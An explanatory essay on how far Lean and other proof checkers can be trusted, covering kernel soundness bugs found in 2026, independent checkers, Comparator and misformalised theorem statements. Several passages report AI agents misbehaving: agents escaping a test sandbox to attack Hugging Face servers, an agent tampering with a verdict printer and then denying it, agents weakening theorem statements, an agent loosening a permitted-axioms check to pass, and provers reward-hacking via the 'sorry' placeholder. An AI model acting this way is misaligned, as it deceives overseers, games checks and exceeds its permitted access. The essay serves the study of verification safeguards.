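Lean's logic assumes more than PA or ZFC. It has the same strength as ZFC with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, as two constructions together show. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to build a model of set theory inside a type theory like Lean's, with more universes allowing more inaccessible cardinals. Mario Carneiro did the reverse, interpreting Lean's types as sets. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough to interpret it.

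A contradiction in ZFC would therefore also give one in Lean, but Lean could be inconsistent even if ZFC is not, if the contradiction came from the inaccessible cardinals. Lean's extra strength lets it prove things that ZFC can't, such as the consistency of ZFC. In principle, a Lean checker could accept a proof that a machine searching for contradictions in ZF never halts. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that the core type theory behind Lean and Rocq, with the law of excluded middle added, proves ZF consistent without any form of the axiom of choice.

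Bresolin and Mamino imagine a Lean proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Someone who believes in ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals should accept the conclusion, because Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean and set theory with those cardinals prove the same theorems about numbers and sets of numbers. Such a person already knows that Lean is consistent, but that isn't enough, since a consistent system can still prove something false. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, yet a proof in that second system would hardly persuade anyone.

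Part of the argument is itself formalised in Lean. The argument doesn't cover all of mathematics, because its language can't be used to make statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

### When consistency is enough

For some statements, consistency does guarantee truth. Let T be a consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic, and let P be a property that a computation can check for any given number. If T proves that no number has P, then no number has P:

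1. Suppose that some number n does have P.
2. The computation that checks n is finite, so T can reproduce it and prove that n has P.
3. T therefore proves that some number has P.
4. T also proves that no number has P, so T is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

Logicians call claims of this form Π₁ statements. The argument doesn't require T's axioms to be true. For example, Robinson arithmetic can reproduce the calculation that refutes Pólya's conjecture, so no consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic can prove the conjecture, even if some of its other axioms are false.

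A consistent theory can still prove a false Σ₁ statement, a claim that some number has P. Let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the same false axiom that made Parikh's rule unsafe. T is consistent if PA is, but it has a one-line proof that some number codes a PA derivation of 0 = 1.

T proves of each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it is not the code, and also proves that some number is the code. These results don't combine into a contradiction, because a derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of the separate results, so it never rules out every number at once. T's axioms hold in a strange structure that has extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones, and one of the extra numbers serves as the code. T also proves that T is inconsistent, since any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in T.

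A reader can guard against this by asking for the number itself. If a proof that some number has P also provides one, the reader can check that number by computation, and T's false axiom no longer matters. If the proof doesn't provide a number, the reader has to rely on Σ₁-soundness, which means that every Σ₁ statement the system proves is true.

| Form of the claim | Example | What a reader needs besides a proof |
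|---|---|---|
| No number has P | This program never halts | Consistency |
| Some number has P | This program halts | Σ₁-soundness, or a number that passes the check |
| For every number a, some number b passes a check that depends on a | There are infinitely many twin primes | Σ₁-soundness |

Σ₁-soundness is enough for the last row because a proof about every a also gives a proof for each particular a, and each of those proves a Σ₁ statement. More complicated claims need stronger forms of soundness.

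### Programs that halt and programs that are safe

If a consistent system proves that a program never halts, the program never halts, because if it did, a finite calculation could confirm that and contradict the proof. A proof that a program does halt is less reliable, as Aaronson's example of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" showed. A proof that also gives the number of steps is safer, because anyone with enough time can run the program for that many steps and check whether it halts.

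Accepting the fifth Busy Beaver value requires very little trust in the logic. The proof must show that a particular five-state machine halts after the stated number of steps and that no five-state machine halts later. Running that machine settles the first part. The second part is a Π₁ statement, so if Coq's logic is consistent and its checker worked correctly, the answer is right, even if that logic proves false statements of other kinds.

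*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, November 2026) applies the same reasoning to the safety of computer systems. In the paper, a program is safe if no input leads to a violation, however many steps the program runs. One successful attack refutes a claim of safety, which no number of passed tests can prove. One of the paper's examples is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

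A proof can cover all the inputs at once. The usual method is to find a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. Induction on the number of steps then shows that no violation ever occurs. This conclusion is a Π₁ statement, and Kang and Kim point out that a consistent system can prove such a statement only if it is true.

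The system's consistency is itself a Π₁ statement that testing can't establish, so one unproved assumption has replaced another. Kang and Kim consider this a real improvement because all the proofs in one system share a single assumption, which logicians have studied for a century, whereas each new program would otherwise need its own unproved claim of safety. The proof also covers only a mathematical model of the program. A valid proof about the tested model would not have stopped the agents that got out in July, because they used a component for downloading software packages that could also be made to send requests the model didn't include.

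Many properties people want from a program are not safety claims in this sense. The claim that an emergency shutdown will eventually finish is a Σ₁ statement, and a consistent but unsound system could prove it about a shutdown that runs forever. An engineer can avoid this problem by proving a time limit instead. The claim that no shutdown takes more than a thousand steps is a Π₁ statement, so a proof of it can be trusted as long as the logic is consistent. A time limit is also more useful, because it bounds how long anyone has to wait.

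## Can the checking software be fooled?

A proof checker can have bugs even if its logic is consistent. An author who cannot derive 2 + 2 = 5 may still find an input that makes the software accept an invalid derivation of it. In 2026 people found several such inputs for Lean, mostly with the help of AI systems, and in July two separate checkers accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture.

Only the kernel of a proof assistant can accept theorems, so how easily an input can fool the assistant depends on how much the kernel has to do and what it runs on.

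### Two kinds of kernel

One design comes from LCF, a program that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, credits Milner with discovering that a checker doesn't need to store proofs. Some programming languages let only a few chosen functions create a certain kind of data. In LCF the data are theorems and the functions are the rules of deduction. The function for modus ponens takes two theorems and, if they have the forms A and A → B, returns the theorem B. The rest of the system, however complicated, can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions, so they check each step as it happens. HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design.

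According to Rocq's *Core language*, tactics in Rocq gradually build a "proof term", the whole proof in the core language, and the kernel then checks the finished term. Lean works the same way. This takes more memory, but it meets the de Bruijn criterion directly, because anyone can export the term to a file and check it with a different program. To double-check an LCF-style proof, one has to run it again or make the system record its steps.

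Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, considers the stored terms a waste of tens of megabytes and says that the barriers in the programming language make cheating impossible. That depends on the language, and Kubota reports that Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer, objected that HOL Light has a safe kernel but runs in OCaml, an unsafe environment. Wenzel also wrote in 2016 that no LCF-style system had ever been 100 per cent correct. Neither design helps if one of the basic rules is wrong, as Peano Lab's teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out.

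Kernels differ greatly in size. HOL Light's is about 500 lines of code in a single file, and the only computation it performs is substituting an argument into a function. Lean's is thousands of lines of C++. It runs recursive functions, tests whether two expressions compute to the same result, and handles inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. The kernel must check that each definition makes sense and generate the matching principle of induction.

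Lean's first developers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, where complicated features had interacted to produce a series of soundness bugs. Carneiro writes that this worked for Lean 3, whose kernel had no reported soundness bugs in its entire release history. Lean 4 kept a C++ kernel but added fast arithmetic on large numbers, more complicated inductive types and other features, which introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro concludes that looking at an older system and trying harder isn't enough to prevent such bugs.

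### What the kernel runs on

A compiler translates the kernel into machine code, a runtime library manages its memory, and an operating system and a processor run it. A fault in any of these could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. For instance, since September 2026 Lean has required version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), bugs in earlier versions of GMP could in rare cases make Lean produce unsound results.

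A proof about a program doesn't cover these layers either, unless somebody has included them. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a data-compression program that had been verified in Lean. Running it on large numbers of unusual inputs exposed a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which the proof had assumed to work correctly.

Accidental faults at this level are not very worrying, because most would crash the checker or make it reject a good proof, and a second run on another machine would expose many of the others. An author looking for a fault to exploit is more dangerous.

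### The faults of 2026

Tristan Stérin had used AI systems to search for contradictions in Rocq and Lean before the run of Lean faults that summer. In March, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote that at least one independent kernel had caught each bug.

On 22 July the Lean team released version 4.32.1 to fix a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel skipped a check on "opaque" definitions, whose contents later proofs can't use, although it made the same check on ordinary definitions and theorems. A malicious program could use this fault to get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, such a program could already cheat in more direct ways.

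The next fault attracted far more attention and involved the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

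The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel to prove a contradiction. The same trick would have proved the Collatz conjecture or 2 + 2 = 5, so the disproof revealed nothing about the Collatz procedure. The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, in which a new type appears inside another, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad definition, but programs can bypass it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

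De Moura then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated fault in how it handled projections, expressions that pick one component out of a structure. Kumar's disproof was built so that the part Lean's kernel never inspected was one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the report about Lean, so only the older version of nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models strong enough to find such faults had simply become available.

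The developers kept looking for faults, and Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included twelve changes to the kernel and related checks. The release notes describe five of them as fixes for soundness faults, including the two from July, and a sixth as a fix for a possible fault. The other six made the kernel stricter in places where nobody knew of an exploit.

Later that summer, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside Lean's kernel while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch between the logical definition of a function that cuts up strings and its compiled version. Lean has an optional feature that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom, so the mismatch could be used to derive a contradiction and, from that, Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers merged a fix for a memory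 problem about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

Lean 4.34.0, on 14 September, fixed three more faults, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored earlier results about which expressions are equal in a way that made its answers depend on the order of the questions.
- When the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, it carried on as if the answer were no, when it should have rejected the expression.
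- A counter in the runtime's memory management could overflow, which could corrupt the kernel's data on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

All three needed a deliberately constructed input. According to the release notes, they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to people who only compile their own work. This is reassuring for most mathematicians, but less so for anyone who wants to accept proofs from an untrusted source much more capable than they are.

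### How much do independent kernels help?

The 2026 faults are a good test of Lean's defences, because each got past at least one of them.

| Fault | What stopped it | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque definitions | Building the proof separately from the kernel | Lean's kernel |
| Nested inductive types | An up-to-date nanoda | Lean's kernel, a week-old nanoda with its own fault, Lean4Lean |
| Compiled string function | A look at the list of axioms used | Lean's ordinary report of success |
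| Stored results about equality | nanoda | Lean's kernel |
| Test for propositions | Probably Lean4Lean | Lean's kernel, nanoda |
| Memory counter | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime | Lean's kernel |

De Moura's remark in March holds only in a weak form. For each kernel fault whose details are public, at least one independent kernel in its current version would apparently have rejected the bad proof. But it wasn't always the same kernel, and a reader who ran the usual pair, Lean's kernel and nanoda, would have accepted a bad proof because of the faulty test for propositions.

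Checking a proof with two kernels is a strong defence against honest mistakes, because the same proof would have to trigger a fault in both by accident. A hostile author needs only a usable fault in each kernel, and can exploit both faults in one file, as the Collatz disproof did. If each kernel independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that the author can find and use, the chance that both do is 1 per cent. This is a tenfold improvement over one kernel, but much weaker protection than the rarity of accidental errors would suggest.

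The checkers' chances of being fooled are not fully independent either. In September, Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as Lean's kernel, apparently because its author had made the same mistake. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, inherited the July fault because its code for inductive types is a port of the code in Lean's kernel. It is also written in Lean and shares Lean's runtime, so it could share faults like the one in the memory counter. Anyone who writes a new kernel needs to know exactly what the old one should accept, and where no complete specification exists, the easiest place to look is the old kernel's code.

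More kernels would help if different people wrote them in different languages. In June 2026 Lean's developers listed four: the C++ original, nanoda, Lean4Lean and nanobruijn. After the Collatz case they promised to support more independent checkers and more testing. In Lean's release notes, they urged people who deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### Comparator

Lean lets authors extend the language with their own programs, which run while a file compiles. A dishonest author can use these programs to interfere with the system or change what a statement means. A tool called lean4checker runs stored proofs through the kernel again, but Lean's manual says this is meaningful only if the authors are not "very cunningly malicious".

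Comparator is a stricter tool for proofs from people one doesn't trust. The reader writes the theorem statement in one file, and the author supplies a proof in another. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool then works as follows:

1. It compiles the author's file in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data.
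3. It checks that the author's theorem has the same statement as the reader's, including every definition the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses no axioms except those the reader allows.
5. It passes the exported proofs to Lean's kernel and, if the reader wishes, to nanoda.

The author's programs therefore never run alongside the kernel that makes the final decision. This separation stopped the fault Hulin found, and the list of permitted axioms would normally stop proofs like the one from Trail of Bits. The separation can't help if the exported data exploit a fault in the kernel itself. Two of the five soundness faults that Lean 4.33.0 fixed could get a false theorem past Comparator unless the reader also used an external checker such as nanoda.

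Comparator's guarantee also depends on the reader's own file and the libraries it imports being trustworthy. The reader must not have compiled the author's file beforehand, since that could have altered the reader's file. The sandbox must also work, and Comparator's instructions include a precaution against a known weakness in the current sandbox, which a later version of Linux is due to fix. If nanoda is switched on, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct, because both must accept the proof.

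Lean's manual recommends Comparator for high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. Two formal-methods specialists have publicly bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny.

### A smaller kernel

Paulson responded to the Collatz case in a blog post called *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a monstrous new one the next day. But he thought Lean's kernel was doing work that didn't belong there.

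In HOL Light, a user can also define inductive types and recursive functions, but the kernel has no special rules for them. Code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler objects and proves their properties using the same few rules as any other proof. If that code omits a check, the construction fails or produces something the user didn't want, but it can't produce a false theorem. The missing check in July would therefore have been an ordinary bug in HOL Light, because its code for nested inductive types can create theorems only through the kernel.

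Paulson argues that only systems that store proofs seem to need so much in the kernel. If every small step has to go into a stored term, a long calculation produces an enormous term, which tempts designers to let the kernel do the calculation instead. Lean's kernel can confirm the result of a long calculation directly, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step by the basic rules. Many users of Lean and Rocq also want to run their definitions as programs.

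Breitner has tried a compromise that leaves Lean's kernel as it is. His tool lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler constructions and checks those. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from the September fault in how equality results were stored, and Breitner's tool and nanoda each caught both.

Paulson's argument is convincing for the kernel itself. A 500-line program is much easier to read in full than one with thousands of lines, and it has fewer special cases to get wrong. But a small kernel still relies on a compiler, a runtime and a machine.

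### Checkers with a proof of correctness

Since the LessWrong argument of 2010, people have carried out the idea of proving a checker correct for every possible input, some more completely than others.

Candle, a version of HOL Light, is the most completely verified of these checkers. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented it in 2022. Kumar also published the false Collatz disproof. He and others had earlier used set theory to define what statements in HOL Light's logic mean, and shown that every rule leads from true statements to true ones. The Candle team extended this down to the machine code. They proved that every fact the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. The proof covers the compiler as well as the kernel, because Candle is written in CakeML, a language whose compiler has also been proved correct. They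 did the whole proof in HOL4, another proof assistant.

MetaRocq does something similar for Rocq, using Rocq itself. Its developers formalized the rules of Rocq's logic and built a checker that provably accepts exactly what those rules allow. They did this because Rocq's kernel had averaged about one critical bug a year. The published version left out the module system and a few other features, so it doesn't cover everything the ordinary kernel accepts. The proof also covers only the checker as a Rocq program, not everything beneath it down to the processor.

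Lean4Lean is less finished. Carneiro has written down the main typing rules, proved basic facts about them, and proved that parts of his checker follow them. The proof doesn't cover inductive types, because the formal rules don't yet state precisely what a valid inductive definition adds to the system. The Collatz fault was in this gap. If the proof had covered inductive types, Carneiro would probably have discovered that Lean4Lean lacked the check too. His earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent doesn't apply directly to Lean 4 either, because nested inductive types and another new feature changed the rules.

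Even in the best case, some things must be taken on trust. Because of the second incompleteness theorem, each project has to assume something. Candle's theorem assumes a suitable universe of sets, and MetaRocq's assumes that every computation in Rocq's logic ends. Candle's theorem is also about a mathematical model of a processor, and a real chip may behave differently. HOL4, which checked Candle's correctness proof, is an ordinary program, and a fault in it could have let through a mistake in that proof.

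These remaining risks are much smaller than the original one. A hostile author can study Lean's kernel and design a proof to exploit any fault they find. A fault in HOL4 would help that author only if it had affected a proof that other people finished years earlier and had left a real flaw in Candle.

### Checkers written by AI agents

AI systems may make verified checkers much cheaper to build. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project from November in which AI agents, mainly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications.

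The project concerned solvers, which many verification tools rely on in place of a kernel. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turns the question of whether a program is correct into formulas and passes them to a solver called z3. Each formula describes a way the program could go wrong, so Verus accepts the program if z3 reports that none of them can be satisfied. Anyone can check the values a solver finds to satisfy a formula, but if it reports that there are none, there is nothing to check unless it also provides a proof.

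The agents modified z3 to write such proofs, and they built two checkers for most kinds of proof. One came from a theory in Isabelle and was proved sound. The other was a faster Rust program, which Verus verified. Verus relies on z3, so to avoid circular reasoning the agents also had the checkers confirm every z3 answer that Verus had used in the verification.

They certified all 3,726 formulas from 20 pieces of software. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and a separate verified method handled the other 16. Most of the formulas came from the three Rust checkers themselves, and the rest came from small examples, so Philipp cautions that the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. The agents did the same for clingo, a solver for search problems described by logical rules. Both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of the 15,693 runs that could produce them. The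 work also uncovered soundness faults in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3.

An early version of one checker would still pass verification after someone swapped two commands so that it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The correctness theorem covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed, so the agents had to extend the theorem. Four of six independent reviews of another specification found serious flaws, including one that let a bogus result through, although all the agents' own tests had passed each time. In a trial attack on the project's safeguards, one agent altered the function that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

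Philipp publishes a list of what users still have to trust. It includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust programs, the programs that read input files, and the specifications. It no longer includes the solvers' answers or anything the agents claim about their own work.

### Has trust only moved?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on social processes, think such lists miss the point. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) responds to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, which included full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton complain that formal statements may not match the original problems and that unreadable proofs teach nobody anything. They also complain that automated checking still requires trust, but hides it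 in software that mathematicians can't inspect.

They say a reader has to trust the language model that produced the argument, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the operating system and the people who wrote the kernel. They cite a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who described a compiler that secretly adds a fault to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The fault would not appear in the source code of any of these programs. They also object to the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page and cite what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs".

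They are right about the promise, since nobody could reasonably call the software absolutely correct after that summer. But their list of what a reader must trust is too long. It doesn't need to include the language model, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on where a proof came from. Kang and Kim make the same point when they separate the system that proposes proofs from the one that checks them. The theorem's statement does have to be translated correctly into Lean, and a person can read it, but a mistake in translating the proof can only make the proof fail.

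Thompson's attack is a real possibility, but there are defences against it. In 2009, David A. Wheeler showed how to detect a compromised compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated one and comparing the results. Readers can also check a proof with kernels written in different languages, which need different compilers, so a hidden fault would have to be in all of them to go unnoticed.

DeMillo and Lipton write that nanoda failed in the Collatz case because it shared blind spots with Lean's kernel. According to de Moura's postmortem, the two programs had unrelated faults, and the current version of nanoda no longer had the fault. DeMillo and Lipton's description better fits the September fault in the test for propositions.

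Their most serious warning is of a "single point of collapse". Mathematicians build new formal proofs on old ones, so a single false theorem in a shared library could make every statement provable, and nobody reads enough of the library to notice. The faults of 2026 needed deliberately constructed inputs, so an honest contributor is unlikely to have added a false theorem. A hostile contributor could still add one while a fault remained unknown. Once someone has fixed the fault, though, the corrected kernel can recheck the whole library. Any theorem that relied on the fault would then fail, along with every result that depended on it, and the other proofs would still stand.

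## Does the accepted theorem say what the reader thinks it says?

Rechecking a library with a corrected kernel wouldn't expose a theorem that has a valid proof but states the wrong thing. A checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but the reader believes a sentence in ordinary mathematical language, and somebody had to translate between the two. If they differ in meaning, the formal statement is a misformalisation.

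A dishonest author could spread a falsehood without breaking the logic or the software, by proving a true statement that looks like a different, false one. Most known misformalisations are honest mistakes, but they show how easy this would be.

### A theorem with impossible conditions

The sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … has period 3, because moving three places along never changes the value. It also has periods 6 and 9, but 3 is the least. Suppose someone wants to formalise a theorem about least periods and puts three conditions on a sequence w and a natural number N:

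- H1: N > 0
- H2: w(i + N) = w(i) for every i
- H3: for every natural number M < N, it is not the case that w(i + M) = w(i) for every i

The third condition is supposed to mean that no smaller number is a period. But the natural numbers in most proof assistants start at 0, which allows the following derivation:

1. 0 < N, by H1
2. It is not the case that w(i + 0) = w(i) for every i, from line 1 and H3 with M = 0
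3. w(i + 0) = w(i) for every i, because i + 0 = i
4. 2 + 2 = 5, from lines 2 and 3, because anything follows from a contradiction

A correct checker will therefore accept the theorem "if H1, H2 and H3 hold, then 2 + 2 = 5". The logic is still consistent, because proving 2 + 2 = 5 on its own would require a sequence and a number that meet all three conditions, and there are none. But the same four lines also prove every other theorem with these conditions, including one that mathematicians have wanted for decades. Adding "and M > 0" to H3 fixes the problem.

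*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. In one problem, the conditions for a least period contradicted each other, so a prover could solve it without doing any combinatorics.

### Conventions and notation

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, even where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. Lean therefore takes 1/0, the real square root of −1, and the sum of a divergent series to be 0. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0.

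These conventions don't make the system inconsistent. The law x · (1/x) = 1 has the condition x ≠ 0, so nobody can combine it with 1/0 = 0 to derive 0 = 1. But Lean will accept a very short proof that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, since x = 0 does. Mathematicians who saw that theorem on a page would call it false, and it is false under their definition of division.

A formal version of a problem from the 2017 Putnam competition combined one of these conventions with a missing pair of brackets. The problem concerns a power series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … in which every coefficient is 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. *Maestro* (2026), a paper about a team of AI agents that writes Lean proofs, explains that the formal version had "f 1/2", which Lean reads as f(1)/2. This number is rational, for the following reasons:

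1. If only finitely many coefficients were 1, f(2/3) would be a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, so it could not be 3/2.
2. So infinitely many coefficients are 1, and the series for f(1) diverges.
3. Lean gives a divergent series the value 0, so f(1)/2 = 0.

Series that meet the conditions exist, so the formal statement was false, and the agents proved its negation in Lean. Someone who read only the name of the problem might have thought the agents had refuted a true theorem. Across several benchmarks, the agents refuted 22 statements, most of which had errors in the formalisation. At least one was already wrong in the research paper it came from.

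### Assumptions, axioms and placeholders

A formal theorem can also be weaker than the original because it assumes more or concludes less. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found translations that kept an inequality but left out the question of when the two sides are equal. In a formal version of Paul Erdős's problem 480, someone had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

Another Erdős problem, number 124, was still open when Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved its formal version. The proof was valid but trivial, because the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed the difference until then. A report that AI had solved the open problem would have misled readers about Erdős's question, even though the statement in the Lean file had been proved.

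An author can also declare the desired theorem as an axiom, so that the proof only has to cite it. A milder version is to take a difficult published result as an axiom and build on it. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) accepts that this may sometimes be reasonable, but thinks every extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Unfinished proofs work in a similar way. Lean users can postpone a step by writing "sorry", which Lean replaces with a special axiom that proves anything. Lean normally prints a warning, and many testing programs also search the file for the word. Both precautions could fail for proofs that used "apply?", a command that searches the library for a useful lemma. In some older versions of Lean, when the command found no lemma, it could insert the axiom without a warning, and the word "sorry" never appeared in the author's text.

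Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured the effect on one AI prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. They gave it 659 Putnam problems, first asking for complete proofs and then adding a search over possible proof plans. With 32 attempts per problem, the prover seemed to solve 13 problems without the search and 27 with it. Bodla and Yang then used Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof. Four of the 13 proofs found without the search rested on the placeholder, as did 11 of the 27 found with it. With 128 attempts per problem, the counts were 8 of 18 without the search and 19 of 44 with it.

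Two other provers produced no such proofs. The faulty proofs may reflect training more than the difficulty of the problems. Developers often train provers by rewarding them for whatever the software accepts, so a prover can learn to use a loophole without understanding it.

### Misleading display

Even if the stored formula is correct, readers see only what the program prints. Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) studied systems that can't correctly read back their own output. According to Kubota, Wiedijk called a system Pollack-consistent if it correctly parses the formulas it has printed, and he examined HOL Light and Isabelle, among others.

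Suppose a system lets authors use any string as a name, and somebody gives the number 4 the name "5". The system would then display the true theorem 2 + 2 = 4 as "2 + 2 = 5". Typing that back in would produce a different formula, about the real 5, so the system is not Pollack-consistent.

Reading the output back in is a useful test, but it isn't sufficient. If a program printed "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true", every formula would pass the test and the reader would still be misled. The displayed symbols must also mean what people expect. Kubota thinks that complete protection against a malicious author is probably possible only in systems with few interactive features. Readers can avoid part of the problem by writing the statement themselves instead of relying on how the author's file displays it.

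### A long proof by AI agents

These problems are harder to notice in a large project, because the final theorem depends on thousands of intermediate statements and people read few of them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) documents one such project in detail. The theorem MIP∗ = RE implies that two provers sharing quantum entanglement can convince a referee who questions them that a program halts, however long the program takes. Lu and colleagues formalised a central part of the proof in 63 days, with AI agents writing all 126,367 lines of Lean.

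When a proof was difficult, the agents sometimes changed the statement instead of proving it, which Lu and colleagues call "statement drift". One lemma starts from a quantum measurement and produces simpler operators close to it. An early formal version required only that operators of the simpler kind exist, not that they be close to the measurement, and the proof supplied a trivial one on an unrelated space. The original paper also shows that two expressions describe the same operator, but the early version defined the first expression as the second, which left nothing to prove. Another theorem assumed the existence of the object it was supposed to construct.

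The kernel accepted all of these. On 29 April, 114 of the project's 283 target statements were still incomplete, though the project looked nearly finished because it had only one explicit placeholder left. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose to ten. The agents filled the last one on 23 May.

An automatic check listed the axioms behind the important theorems and blocked any change that introduced a new one. On 20 May this check failed because a theorem depended on an unfinished lemma. An agent assigned to repair the failure added the placeholder axiom to the list of permitted axioms, and the check then passed. An audit found the change fourteen minutes later. The next revision restored the list and included a proof of the missing lemma, so the relaxed version never reached the main copy of the project. Lu and colleagues found no other case in which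 an agent had relaxed the list.

The agent had changed the definition of an acceptable result without changing the kernel. The list of permitted axioms therefore has to be kept where the author can't edit it. The project already did this with the instructions for its AI reviewers, which it loaded from a protected copy so that a proposed change couldn't alter the criteria for its own review.

### How common are wrong statements?

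Most of the available figures come from benchmarks. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh report errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a popular set of 488 competition problems. FormalConjectures, a collection of mainly open problems, had 3,604 statements and 511 accepted corrections of misformalisations in October 2026. If each correction concerned a different statement, 14 per cent of the statements would have been wrong, not counting those with undiscovered mistakes.

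Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks. They flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved that 398 were real. These numbers don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and about half of the 398 seem to come from axioms in a single benchmark.

People often write benchmarks quickly, and some let AI systems do the translation. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took more care with *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal by hand, without the proofs, and experienced Lean users reviewed each one. Two AI models then checked the formalisations and found errors in 11, which the team confirmed and fixed. By early October others had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the statements, and nobody had found another misformalisation.

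In seven more cases the AI models found that the published theorem was false as printed, usually for a trivial reason. One theorem bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ = 1, because log 1 = 0, and the paper did not exclude that case. A literal translation of such a theorem is false, so whoever formalises it has to work out what the authors meant or ask them. Lu and colleagues also had to correct two conditions in the published version of their theorem.

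An error rate of 22 per cent after expert review is high, but many of these statements were complicated. The risk depends on the statement and its underlying definitions, not on the length of the proof. A reader could hardly misread 2 + 2 = 5 in Peano arithmetic. Several of the 50 theorems also have elementary statements, although their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups. A reader can check these statements without understanding any of that enormous proof. By contrast, Browning and colleagues judged that 30 of the journal's 207 recent papers had main theorems that would take a major research project just to state in Lean.

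### What readers can do

The basic remedy is for somebody who knows the subject to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, down to definitions they already trust. A co-author of the original quantum paper did this for the final theorem of Lu and colleagues. It is far less work than reading 126,367 lines, but reviewers doing exactly this had missed the 11 errors in the *Annals* statements.

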